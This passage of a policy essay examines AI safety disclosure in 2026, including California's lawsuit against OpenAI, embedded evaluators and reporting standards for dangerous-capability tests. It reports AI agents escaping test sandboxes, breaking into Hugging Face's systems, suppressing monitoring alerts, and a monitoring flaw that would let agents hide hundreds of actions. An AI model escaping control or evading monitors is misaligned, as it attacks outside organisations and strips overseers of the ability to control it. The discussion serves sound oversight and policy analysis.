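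Still, OpenAI made the August proposal when it badly needed to show that it took safety seriously, and it was already paying for much of what it wanted to make compulsory. As Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it, the proposal deals more with what companies must monitor than with what they must disclose. Better monitoring would give companies more to report, but only if the definition of an incident covered what they found.

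### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. On 1 October he served OpenAI with a subpoena, which his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a community or a considerable number of people. Press accounts of the suit don't mention SB 53, but the state could still rely on it indirectly, because breaking SB 53 would be an unlawful practice.

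The older laws have practical advantages for the state, which doesn't have to fit the attack into SB 53's definition of an incident or show a risk of catastrophe. SB 53 provides only for fines, whereas Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI monitor its models and test them securely. OpenAI's new framework also contains little about models it has not released. Spitzer used consumer fraud law against GlaxoSmithKline because he had no disclosure statute, whereas the one Bonta had seems not to have covered the conduct he most objected to.

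He is seeking fines of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, much lower than those under SB 53. The two named defendants are OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement or each person misled as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct.

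### What the state says OpenAI hid

According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. In the complaint, he calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive.

One sentence in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows why such a claim can be hard to prove. OpenAI lists "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" among its security measures, meaning that models run in an isolated environment with limited access to outside networks. It published this in May, the same month that employees noticed supposedly isolated agents communicating. But a company can truthfully say that it isolates its models even if the isolation later fails. The state would have a stronger case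 if the people responsible for the statement knew that agents were getting out.

Bonta also says OpenAI answered his questions poorly. The company told his office that it had "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing", according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The state accuses the company of stonewalling the investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta received no detailed information about dozens of the incidents. His office told the Los Angeles Times that the full extent of the problem was unknown because OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions" (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

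The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's own reports and, as IBTimes UK notes, doesn't mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the incidents may have been minor. Only the missing details would show how many were serious, so if most were harmless, withholding those details hurts OpenAI too.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that the other leading developers had also found. He added that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem since the attack, including by publishing technical and independent reports, and that it would keep cooperating with the attorney general. Other developers' agents have also broken into outside systems. This weakens the charge that OpenAI was unusually careless, but it doesn't answer the charge that it misled people. A few days before California sued, Public Citizen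 and other nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google and SpaceX as well as OpenAI to halt further AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*.

Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November (Reuters, *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*). The case was then less than a week old, and no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

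### The five tests in 2026

Four of the leading American developers admitted in 2026 that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems, so disclosure of at least some serious incidents is fairly common among them. These admissions reveal little about incidents that no victim or reporter noticed, but OpenAI's private count of more than 80 incidents suggests that there were many.

Developers published system cards more promptly in 2026 than in 2025. In 2025 critics complained that Google and xAI had released major models without reports, while in 2026 the Midas Project complained about what OpenAI's reports left out. Incident disclosures were slower and less complete, and someone other than the developer first made three of the five cases public.

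OpenAI defended itself by claiming that it had followed the rules, correctly interpreted. Under the International Court of Justice's reasoning in the Nicaragua case, this defense supports the rules, because the company accepted that it had to follow its framework and disputed only its meaning. The argument deserves less credit the second time, because OpenAI knew after the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex how closely outsiders would read its next framework, and it still wrote one that leaves them unsure which results it must publish.

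Criticism now comes from a state attorney general who can demand documents and ask a court for penalties, which is far more serious than a letter from lawmakers. But he appears to have sued under general laws that protect the public from dangerous and deceptive businesses, so the suit is better evidence that companies mustn't mislead people about safety than that they must publish particular facts about their models.

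Disclosure also became riskier for companies. In September 2025, Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* predicted that courts could use companies' published safety policies to judge whether they had taken reasonable care. California's complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures about its agents, and OpenAI supplied the most damaging number in the complaint. Other developers may respond by telling the public and the state less, unless they expect silence to be riskier. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their break-ins in July and August, before they could see how California would use OpenAI's admissions.

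## Who receives the information: regulators or the public

OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the public learned the number only when he sued. Much of what the new laws require developers to disclose also goes to officials, and often nobody else sees it.

The table shows who receives each kind of fact. Evaluators mostly depend on what a developer agrees to show them.

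| Item | Public | Regulator | Business customer | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | EU: a summary with the largest web sources. California: documentation under AB 2013 | EU and China: more detail, on request | EU: type and origin | By agreement |
| Computing power | No duty | EU: the amount, on request, and notice above 10^25 operations | No duty | By agreement |
| Risk tests | California: summaries at release. EU: summaries only where necessary | EU: the Model Report. China: a security assessment | No duty | Illinois: auditors, from 2028. Otherwise by agreement |
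| Internal use | California: the developer's general approach | California: summaries every three months. EU: a description in the Model Report | No duty | By agreement |
| Incidents | California: a yearly summary without company names, from 2027 | California: within 15 days. EU: within 2 to 15 days | No duty | By agreement |

No law in the table requires a developer to publish its computing power, the findings from assessments of its internal use, or its own incidents. Companies sometimes publish this information voluntarily. The G7's Hiroshima reports are public, but they describe a company's general practices. Business customers are entitled to the least information. In Europe, a hospital that builds on a model can find out what type of data went into it but has no legal right to the model's risk test results.

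### China's filings

Under China's disclosure rules, companies report mainly to the state. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilize people have had to file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. The filing includes the company's own assessment of the algorithm's security.

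China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the public a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion must file it with the regulator and carry out a security assessment. Officials can also ask where the training data came from, how much there is and how workers labeled it. In practice, the company must complete the filing before launch, so the regulator acts as a gatekeeper, as medical journals did when they refused to publish unregistered trials.

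Much of the testing concerns forbidden speech. In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee told developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its list of risks starts with content that violates "core socialist values".

The regulator publishes lists of the filings it has accepted. The entry for an algorithm gives the name, type, company, product and filing number, with a short description written by the company. The entry for a generative AI service gives little more than the name, the company and the date. The assessments and test results stay with the state. The generative AI rules don't cover a model that a company uses only internally.

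SemiAnalysis found published safety results for just 3.6% of Chinese model releases, but that count couldn't include results that developers gave only to officials, so Chinese companies may test more than they publish. One advantage of China's lists of filed services over California's system is that anyone can check whether a company has filed a particular service. California doesn't publish a list of the companies that have sent it reports.

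### The case for confidential reporting

Companies most often argue that publication would give away trade secrets. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as compute or training information, is commercially sensitive.

One case supports Anthropic's position. In 2025 it argued that a model posed little risk of sabotage, partly because the model was continuous with earlier ones. It told METR how much effective computing power had grown from one model to the next, so METR could assess a claim that the public could not. But companies sometimes withhold secrets from evaluators too. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a person familiar with the labs' past dealings said that information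 the labs regard as crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging a model's risks.

The argument about attackers has better evidence. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and found two. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that an attacker who combined these flaws with a method of hijacking the agent could take over the computer systems it had access to, and that the attack worked about half the time. Publishing the method immediately would have been reckless. But OpenAI described the flaws publicly in September, so the case supports delaying disclosure more than keeping flaws secret permanently.

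A third argument is that companies are more candid in private. The 80 incidents OpenAI reported seem to support this, but the attorney general was investigating the company at the time, so legal pressure probably explains its answer better than confidentiality does. The next company he questions will also know that its answer may become public.

Finally, officials can ask follow-up questions, while someone reading a system card has only what it contains. The EU's AI Office used this power in August 2026 when it demanded missing training summaries. The power is less useful if a company answers badly, as Bonta says OpenAI did. California's Office of Emergency Services has no specific power to inspect a model if it doubts what it reads.

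### The case for publication

Outside experts do find errors, as supporters of publication argue, but which errors they find depends on what they can see. Public documents help them catch a company contradicting itself, as xAI did when its coding model exceeded the company's own limit on lying.

They are less useful for checking an argument that rests on unpublished evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers had read a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of their questions. The public benefited because METR could publish its verdict, even though much of the evidence remained private.

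A second argument for public disclosure is that regulators may lack staff or come to serve the industry they oversee. The FDA hardly used its powers over clinical trial results, and the Oxford researchers could track overdue trials in its place only because the registry was public. For AI, understaffing is the more pressing concern. California's reports go to an office that mostly deals with earthquakes and wildfires. No one has shown that an AI company has captured its regulator, although experts move between the companies and the bodies that advise or oversee them.

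The last argument matters most for a disclosure norm, because people can criticize a breach only if they can see it. Reporters could count the 22 days before Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But nobody outside OpenAI and the state government can tell whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack under SB 53, so outsiders can't criticize the company if it didn't. Officials could fix part of this without revealing anything sensitive by publishing the date each company filed a report.

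### What companies do with their own models

Deciding whether to inform regulators or the public is hardest when a company uses a model only internally, because the public can't test it. Yet such a model may do the company's most sensitive work. It could tamper with safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt its successor's training data.

California asks developers to summarize the risks of internal deployment, and the EU asks them to describe how they use their models, but neither specifies what to include, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes disclosures in four categories.

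| Category | Examples | Benefit | Risk | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores; share of internal computing that goes to these models | Outsiders can follow the pace of progress | Reveals strategy; may push rivals to speed up | Broad summaries, some after a delay | Detailed computing figures |
| Usage | Tasks; how long models work unsupervised; how much of their work people review | Shows where an accident could do harm | Reveals working methods; attracts criticism | A general list of tasks | Specific systems and degree of autonomy |
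| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it | Reassures outsiders and lets experts find weaknesses | Helps attackers, or the models themselves, get around safeguards | Training methods and general descriptions | Details of particular safeguards |
| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; how staff report problems | Shows whether a company has workable rules | Embarrassment, which may discourage companies from examining themselves | Summaries of policies | Which employees have access; audit details |

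Charnock and colleagues want a report at least every 90 days, and sooner after a significant change. They prefer this to a section in a system card because the card may leave out work that doesn't lead to a particular release.

They recognize that companies will not want to publish all of this, so they name four disclosures to put first: which worrying behaviors a company monitors and how it plans to respond, how its internal models differ from its public ones, what safeguards it uses, and how many changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. Even these might not all be made public. They defend the first partly by arguing that sharing it privately with state officials would be a small burden, and they suggest that the last may also belong in private summaries.

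Charnock and colleagues' definition also has a gap, because it covers only models that do privileged work for the company, such as writing its code or running its evaluations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being evaluated, not running evaluations, so a company could argue that they fall outside the definition.

They believe that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a false report leaves a written record that regulators can use later. That seems optimistic, since a record is useful only if someone can compare it with what happened, and they concede this is difficult without access to the models. They give a good example of what access can achieve. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

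### Redactions and anonymous totals

A developer can publish a document with the sensitive parts removed and let an outsider check the removals. Anthropic did this with a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work. METR received the unredacted report and other material, and assessed, among other things, how much Anthropic had removed and whether its stated reasons were sound (METR, 2026). Readers still have to trust METR, but METR has less reason than Anthropic to hide embarrassing information.

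OpenAI's terms for a pilot in the summer of 2026 were stricter. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not decide for themselves to disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

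Another compromise is for the government to publish totals without naming developers, as California will for incidents. A total may show that incidents are becoming more common, but it can't help a customer choose between developers. The Toxics Release Inventory, by contrast, named polluters, so investors could punish them in 1989.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. This offered a compromise between secrecy and publication, in which the public would read the conclusions of evaluators who had seen information it couldn't.

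Seventeen days later President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team that checks those controls.
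3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work.
4. A committee of independent directors that receives reports from everyone else.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. Unusually, the auditors report to the company's own board. None of the four layers requires a company to publish anything or send anything to the government.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to keep its promise. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Reuters reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticize in public. These are much better terms than METR had in OpenAI's summer pilot.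 Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison omits that a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't ask them to leave. METR can publish its findings, however, while bank examiners normally keep theirs confidential.

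Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture, a consulting firm, has a joint business group with Anthropic, which is paying Accenture for its evaluation. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

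OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | What the public will get |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | An assessment, on terms still to be tested |
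| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Findings, except those about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings; the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's pilot will last six weeks. Apollo won the right to say publicly what it couldn't examine. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable.

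Several researchers complained that this was far less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). When contacted by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

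The rule about employees is a serious weakness. Staff can tell an evaluator what the documents leave out, but they are unlikely to do so if their employer must be told first. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in work with outsiders. All three regard the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why evaluators had to negotiate for access that Altman had already pledged.

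Zvi also objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He still welcomes them, since nobody forced OpenAI to hire credible evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI described the program as supporting its commitments under the accord. The accord sets a lower standard than Altman's promise, because it doesn't mention employee-level access.

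Most of these evaluations had just begun by the end of November, so their terms are easier to judge than their results. The accord's signatories have agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and aim to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Illinois's mandatory audits don't begin until 2028.

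## Whether disclosure informs oversight or only appears to

California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages to outsiders, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which quotes the complaint from CyberScoop. OpenAI's spokesperson cited the company's publications as proof of its openness. The state wanted details of particular incidents, which a company can leave out even when it publishes a great deal.

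Disclosure informs oversight if someone outside the company learns a fact relevant to a decision, can check it, and uses it to decide. The decision might be whether to buy a model, investigate its developer or change a law. A regulator who reads a sound report and correctly decides not to act has also used it.

Transparency theater is disclosure that makes a developer look accountable without helping anyone check or change what it does. It can be unintentional, as when staff sincerely write 200 pages that leave readers no better able to judge the model.

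### Two skeptical arguments

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, argue that being able to see a computer system does not necessarily mean knowing how it works or being able to govern it. They list ten limits of transparency. For example, seeing a problem changes little if the people who see it have no power to act. A company can also hide an important fact among many unimportant ones, and a system can change after people have examined it.

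One reply is that a system card doesn't depend much on seeing inside a model, because developers mostly test what the model does and can measure whether it gives dangerous advice without understanding why. This doesn't address the problem of power, though. Ananny and Crawford worried that people who ask only to look inside a system are asking for too little, but they weren't arguing for secrecy.

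In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) criticize compulsory disclosure in general, blaming the politics behind such laws, companies' weak incentives to disclose well and, above all, recipients' inability to use what they get. Their standard examples are the fine print and online terms that consumers accept without reading. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) concluded that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) urged policymakers to decide which problems need real regulation and what would reduce them.

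Other scholars thought this went too far. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that the book ignores many situations in which disclosure seems to work. In *TMI?*, a review of the book, Bubb treats the best design for disclosure as an open question.

The argument that disclosure fails because people don't read it is weaker for AI than for consumer contracts. Fine print fails partly because millions of busy people would each have to read it, whereas a few dozen specialists can read a system card and warn everyone else. The argument about incentives is stronger for AI, because the developer usually chooses the tests, runs them and writes up the results.

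### Whether the results support the conclusions

Since 2025, several researchers have checked whether developers' published test results justify their safety claims. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) analyzed disclosures from leading developers and found that companies rarely tested a model both before and after adding safeguards, and often reported results too vaguely to inform policy. A reader who sees only one set of results can easily misjudge the danger, because results from before the safeguards indicate what someone could do with the model after getting around them, and results from afterwards show how well the safeguards work.

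Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. His main complaint was that the companies didn't explain why their results indicated safety. OpenAI's model o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI called the test nearly saturated, meaning almost too easy to detect further improvement. Yet OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and didn't say what result would have changed that conclusion.

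Anthropic wrote that one biology test had become too easy to rule out dangerous abilities in Claude Sonnet 3.7. In its later report on Claude 4, it didn't repeat the warning and said only that the new models were below the threshold.

Stein-Perlman also thought companies underestimated their models because they did too little to draw out what the models could do. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 once the company gave the model several attempts.

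He says he picked his examples of poor elicitation selectively, so they don't show how common it is. They also don't show that the models were dangerous. He believes Meta's model did lack dangerous cyber abilities, so in his view Meta reached the right conclusion from a test that couldn't support it.

### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

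| Group | Examples of what a report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat in question, and what score would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability |
| Test design and grading | The number of questions, and how graders marked the answers |
| Elicitation | The model version, which safeguards were on, and how testers tried to draw out the ability |
| Performance | Typical or best scores, the margin of error and the number of runs |
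| Baseline | How human experts did, or another useful comparison |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would disprove it, and how long staff had to consider the results before release |

A report earns one point for meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it. Only information in the report itself counts, so linking to another page, as Anthropic did in its G7 answers, earns no points. A company may leave out sensitive details without penalty if it gives them to an independent body that vouches for them in the report. This is sensible for details that could help someone build a weapon.

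A high STREAM score doesn't mean that a model is safe. A company could earn full marks by clearly describing a bad test, or a good test in which its model showed alarming capabilities, but readers would then have enough information to notice either problem.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard, which all three had helped write, to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report independently before all three settled any differences. They then invited the companies to object, and they published their reasons for each score.

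Some criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. Seven criteria went unmet in all three reports. None of the companies gave a sample question, fully described its elicitation or specified what would disprove its conclusions.

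These were among the most detailed reports available in spring 2025, so others were probably worse. They also came out before STREAM existed. Many of the gaps would be easy to fill, and at least one company had already partly met each of the other 16 criteria.

Two of the gaps could seriously mislead a reader. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini beat them on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the rest. (On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version.)

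OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later tried both models on a harder version that required every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress. SecureBio's recommended method came out after the report, but OpenAI could still have warned that the easier version might hide an improvement.

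Indexes that count topics miss problems like these. Mamirov and colleagues gave safety evaluations and critical risks 45% of the weight in their scores, but measured only coverage. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that gathers published test results into a common format, also leaves readers to decide whether a score is good enough for safety. According to *Audit Cards* (2025), most reports by outside evaluators omit the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had.

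*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that a leading AI conference screen safety claims, which it defines to include claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The conference could reject papers that make such claims without supporting them, as medical journals rejected unregistered trials. But developers publish most system cards on their own websites, outside any conference's review.

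### How to read a failed test

Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 40 of 100 questions correctly on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The developer concludes that the model can't meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. (The example is invented.)

| What the reader needs | An answer that supports the conclusion | An answer that undermines it |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | Untrained people scored 60% and experts 80% | Experts scored 30% |
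| Effort to elicit the ability | Testers turned off refusals, supplied useful tools and allowed several attempts | The model refused 50 questions, and testers marked the refusals as wrong |
| Threshold | Before the test, staff wrote that a score below 60% would rule out the ability | Staff chose the threshold after seeing the score |

If the model refused half of the 100 questions, it got 40 of the other 50 right, or 80%. It would then match the experts in the middle column on the questions it attempted, even though its overall score looked like a failure. Someone who found a way around the refusals might get expert-level help.

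The number of attempts also matters. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Repeated attempts help an expert who can recognize the right answer more than a novice who can't.

With 100 questions, the true score could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 50%. That range is still below a threshold of 60%, so if all three answers are favorable, the reader can conclude that the model probably lacks the ability the test measures. The reader must still trust that the company ran the test as described and that a novice would need help with troubleshooting. Without any of this information, the reader can learn almost nothing from a score of 40% about whether the model is dangerous.

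### What people have done with disclosures

Outsiders have sometimes acted on what developers published, or on an obvious gap.

| Disclosure | What outsiders did | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' voluntary safety frameworks | California legislators cited them as best practice | SB 53 made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers |
| Missing EU training summaries | The AI Office looked for companies without one | It sent binding requests |
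| Google's silence about outside testers | British lawmakers complained | Google confirmed that outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 |
| xAI's limit on lying, and a model's score above it | Critics compared the two | xAI said the limit didn't apply to that model |
| Meta's cybersecurity test results | Researchers repeated the tests | Stein-Perlman reports no change at Meta |

The xAI and Meta cases meet the first two conditions for informing oversight but not the third. Both companies published enough for outsiders to find a problem, but nobody had the power to make either company respond.

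There is little evidence that customers use these documents. The download experiment on Hugging Face gave mixed results, and downloads are a poor measure of careful use, because someone who reads a good card might rightly decide not to use the model.

California's lawsuit is the most prominent use of a developer's own publications so far. According to the Associated Press, the state cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and a research report about a month later that found models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. These documents help the state argue that OpenAI knew the danger. California Attorney General Bonta says in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI was "well aware" that its models behave unpredictably, and that it deliberately left out or removed safeguards while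 training and experimenting with them.

OpenAI had called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", but the Los Angeles Times reported that Bonta's office called it "entirely foreseeable". Publishing more about a risk makes it harder for a company to present an accident as a surprise.

Still, it is hard to say how much the publications influenced the decision to sue, because Bonta also had Hugging Face's account of the attack and OpenAI's answers to his questions. No judge had ruled yet, so the publications had not affected any court decision.

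Other plaintiffs have relied more on journalists. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a nonprofit's suit against five developers, opens with incidents taken largely from news reports, such as a false tip that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. It cites OpenAI's own guide mainly to define an agent.

Even well-publicized facts can reach officials garbled. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" the experimental model behind the attack, when the agents had escaped from an internal test.

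### Whether lawsuits make companies say less

If prosecutors quote a company's admissions in court, its lawyers will probably advise it to admit less. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents on 16 September and promised to favor transparency "even when significance is uncertain". California sued two months later. Another developer might conclude that openness had helped OpenAI little. Because a company can't be made to hand over findings it doesn't have, that developer might even stop looking for problems.

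But the suit also challenges OpenAI's allegedly false statements, such as its assurances of strict control, and its omissions. The Florida Attorney General similarly accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. A company can reduce the risk of such claims by making fewer confident promises, and the public would lose little if those promises were unreliable. Staying silent about an incident is riskier, because the incident may come to light later through a victim, an employee or a subpoena.

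OpenAI kept publishing damaging findings after the state began to investigate. Bonta announced his investigation in September, and both documents mentioned above came out later. That is some evidence against an immediate chilling effect, but OpenAI was under intense scrutiny and had a strong reason to look open. A company that nobody suspects may behave differently. Reuters also reports that developers often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. The lawsuit can't explain much of that delay, which came before California sued.

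A better test would compare how companies behave before and after the suit. If liability discourages candor, outsiders should discover a growing share of incidents before the developer reports them, and system cards should contain fewer specific results. Legislators could reduce that risk by limiting how plaintiffs use incident reports that companies make promptly and voluntarily, while leaving companies liable for the harm and for lying about it. SB 53's good-faith exemption is a small step in that direction.

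### Empty reports and unused ones

A report can fail because it contains too little, or because its readers can't do anything with it. When Microsoft answered a question about its training data by saying that it followed the law, even an expert could have learned little from the answer. A better form, or a regulator who rejects such answers, would help.

Some reports are useful to some readers but not others. Even if a developer tests a model carefully and publishes its weights, the safety results may no longer apply if another company retrains the model to sell it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) therefore proposes a checklist that covers whether someone retested the model after such changes.

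Other reports contain useful facts but go to people who lack the staff, expertise or authority to use them, as may happen at California's Office of Emergency Services. More detail would not solve this problem and could worsen it by giving a small staff more to read. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that Attorney General Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Such staff could use a technical report to write questions that a company has to answer.

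Critics sometimes call disclosure theater both when a company's report is unclear or can't be checked and when the government hasn't hired anyone to read it, but only the first failure is the developer's fault.

### Whether writing a report disciplines the writer

Even an unread report might do some good. To write it, staff have to run the tests, explain the results and get colleagues to approve the explanation. They may notice a missing safeguard or hesitate to sign a claim they can't defend. Gebru and colleagues designed their datasheets partly for this purpose, and some participants in the G7 process reported better internal coordination.

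A company that notices a problem may not fix it. OpenAI acknowledged deep in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex that its safeguards might not appear to meet its framework, and released the model anyway. Writers can also avoid awkward subjects. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites interviews with developers who were selective about which ethical issues they documented. If companies have software write their cards, as that paper explores, writers would probably lose much of the benefit of doing it themselves.

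The download experiment can't show whether writing disclosures makes developers more careful, because a researcher, not the models' developers, wrote the cards. A company could test this better by having some teams draft a report before deciding whether to release a product and others draft it afterwards. If writing does make developers more careful, the first group should delay more releases or add more safeguards.

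Without such an experiment, the dates are a partial check. A report started after launch can't have influenced the launch, though the tests behind it might have. Internal records would show more, especially drafts, staff objections and minutes of release decisions. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could ask to see these records.
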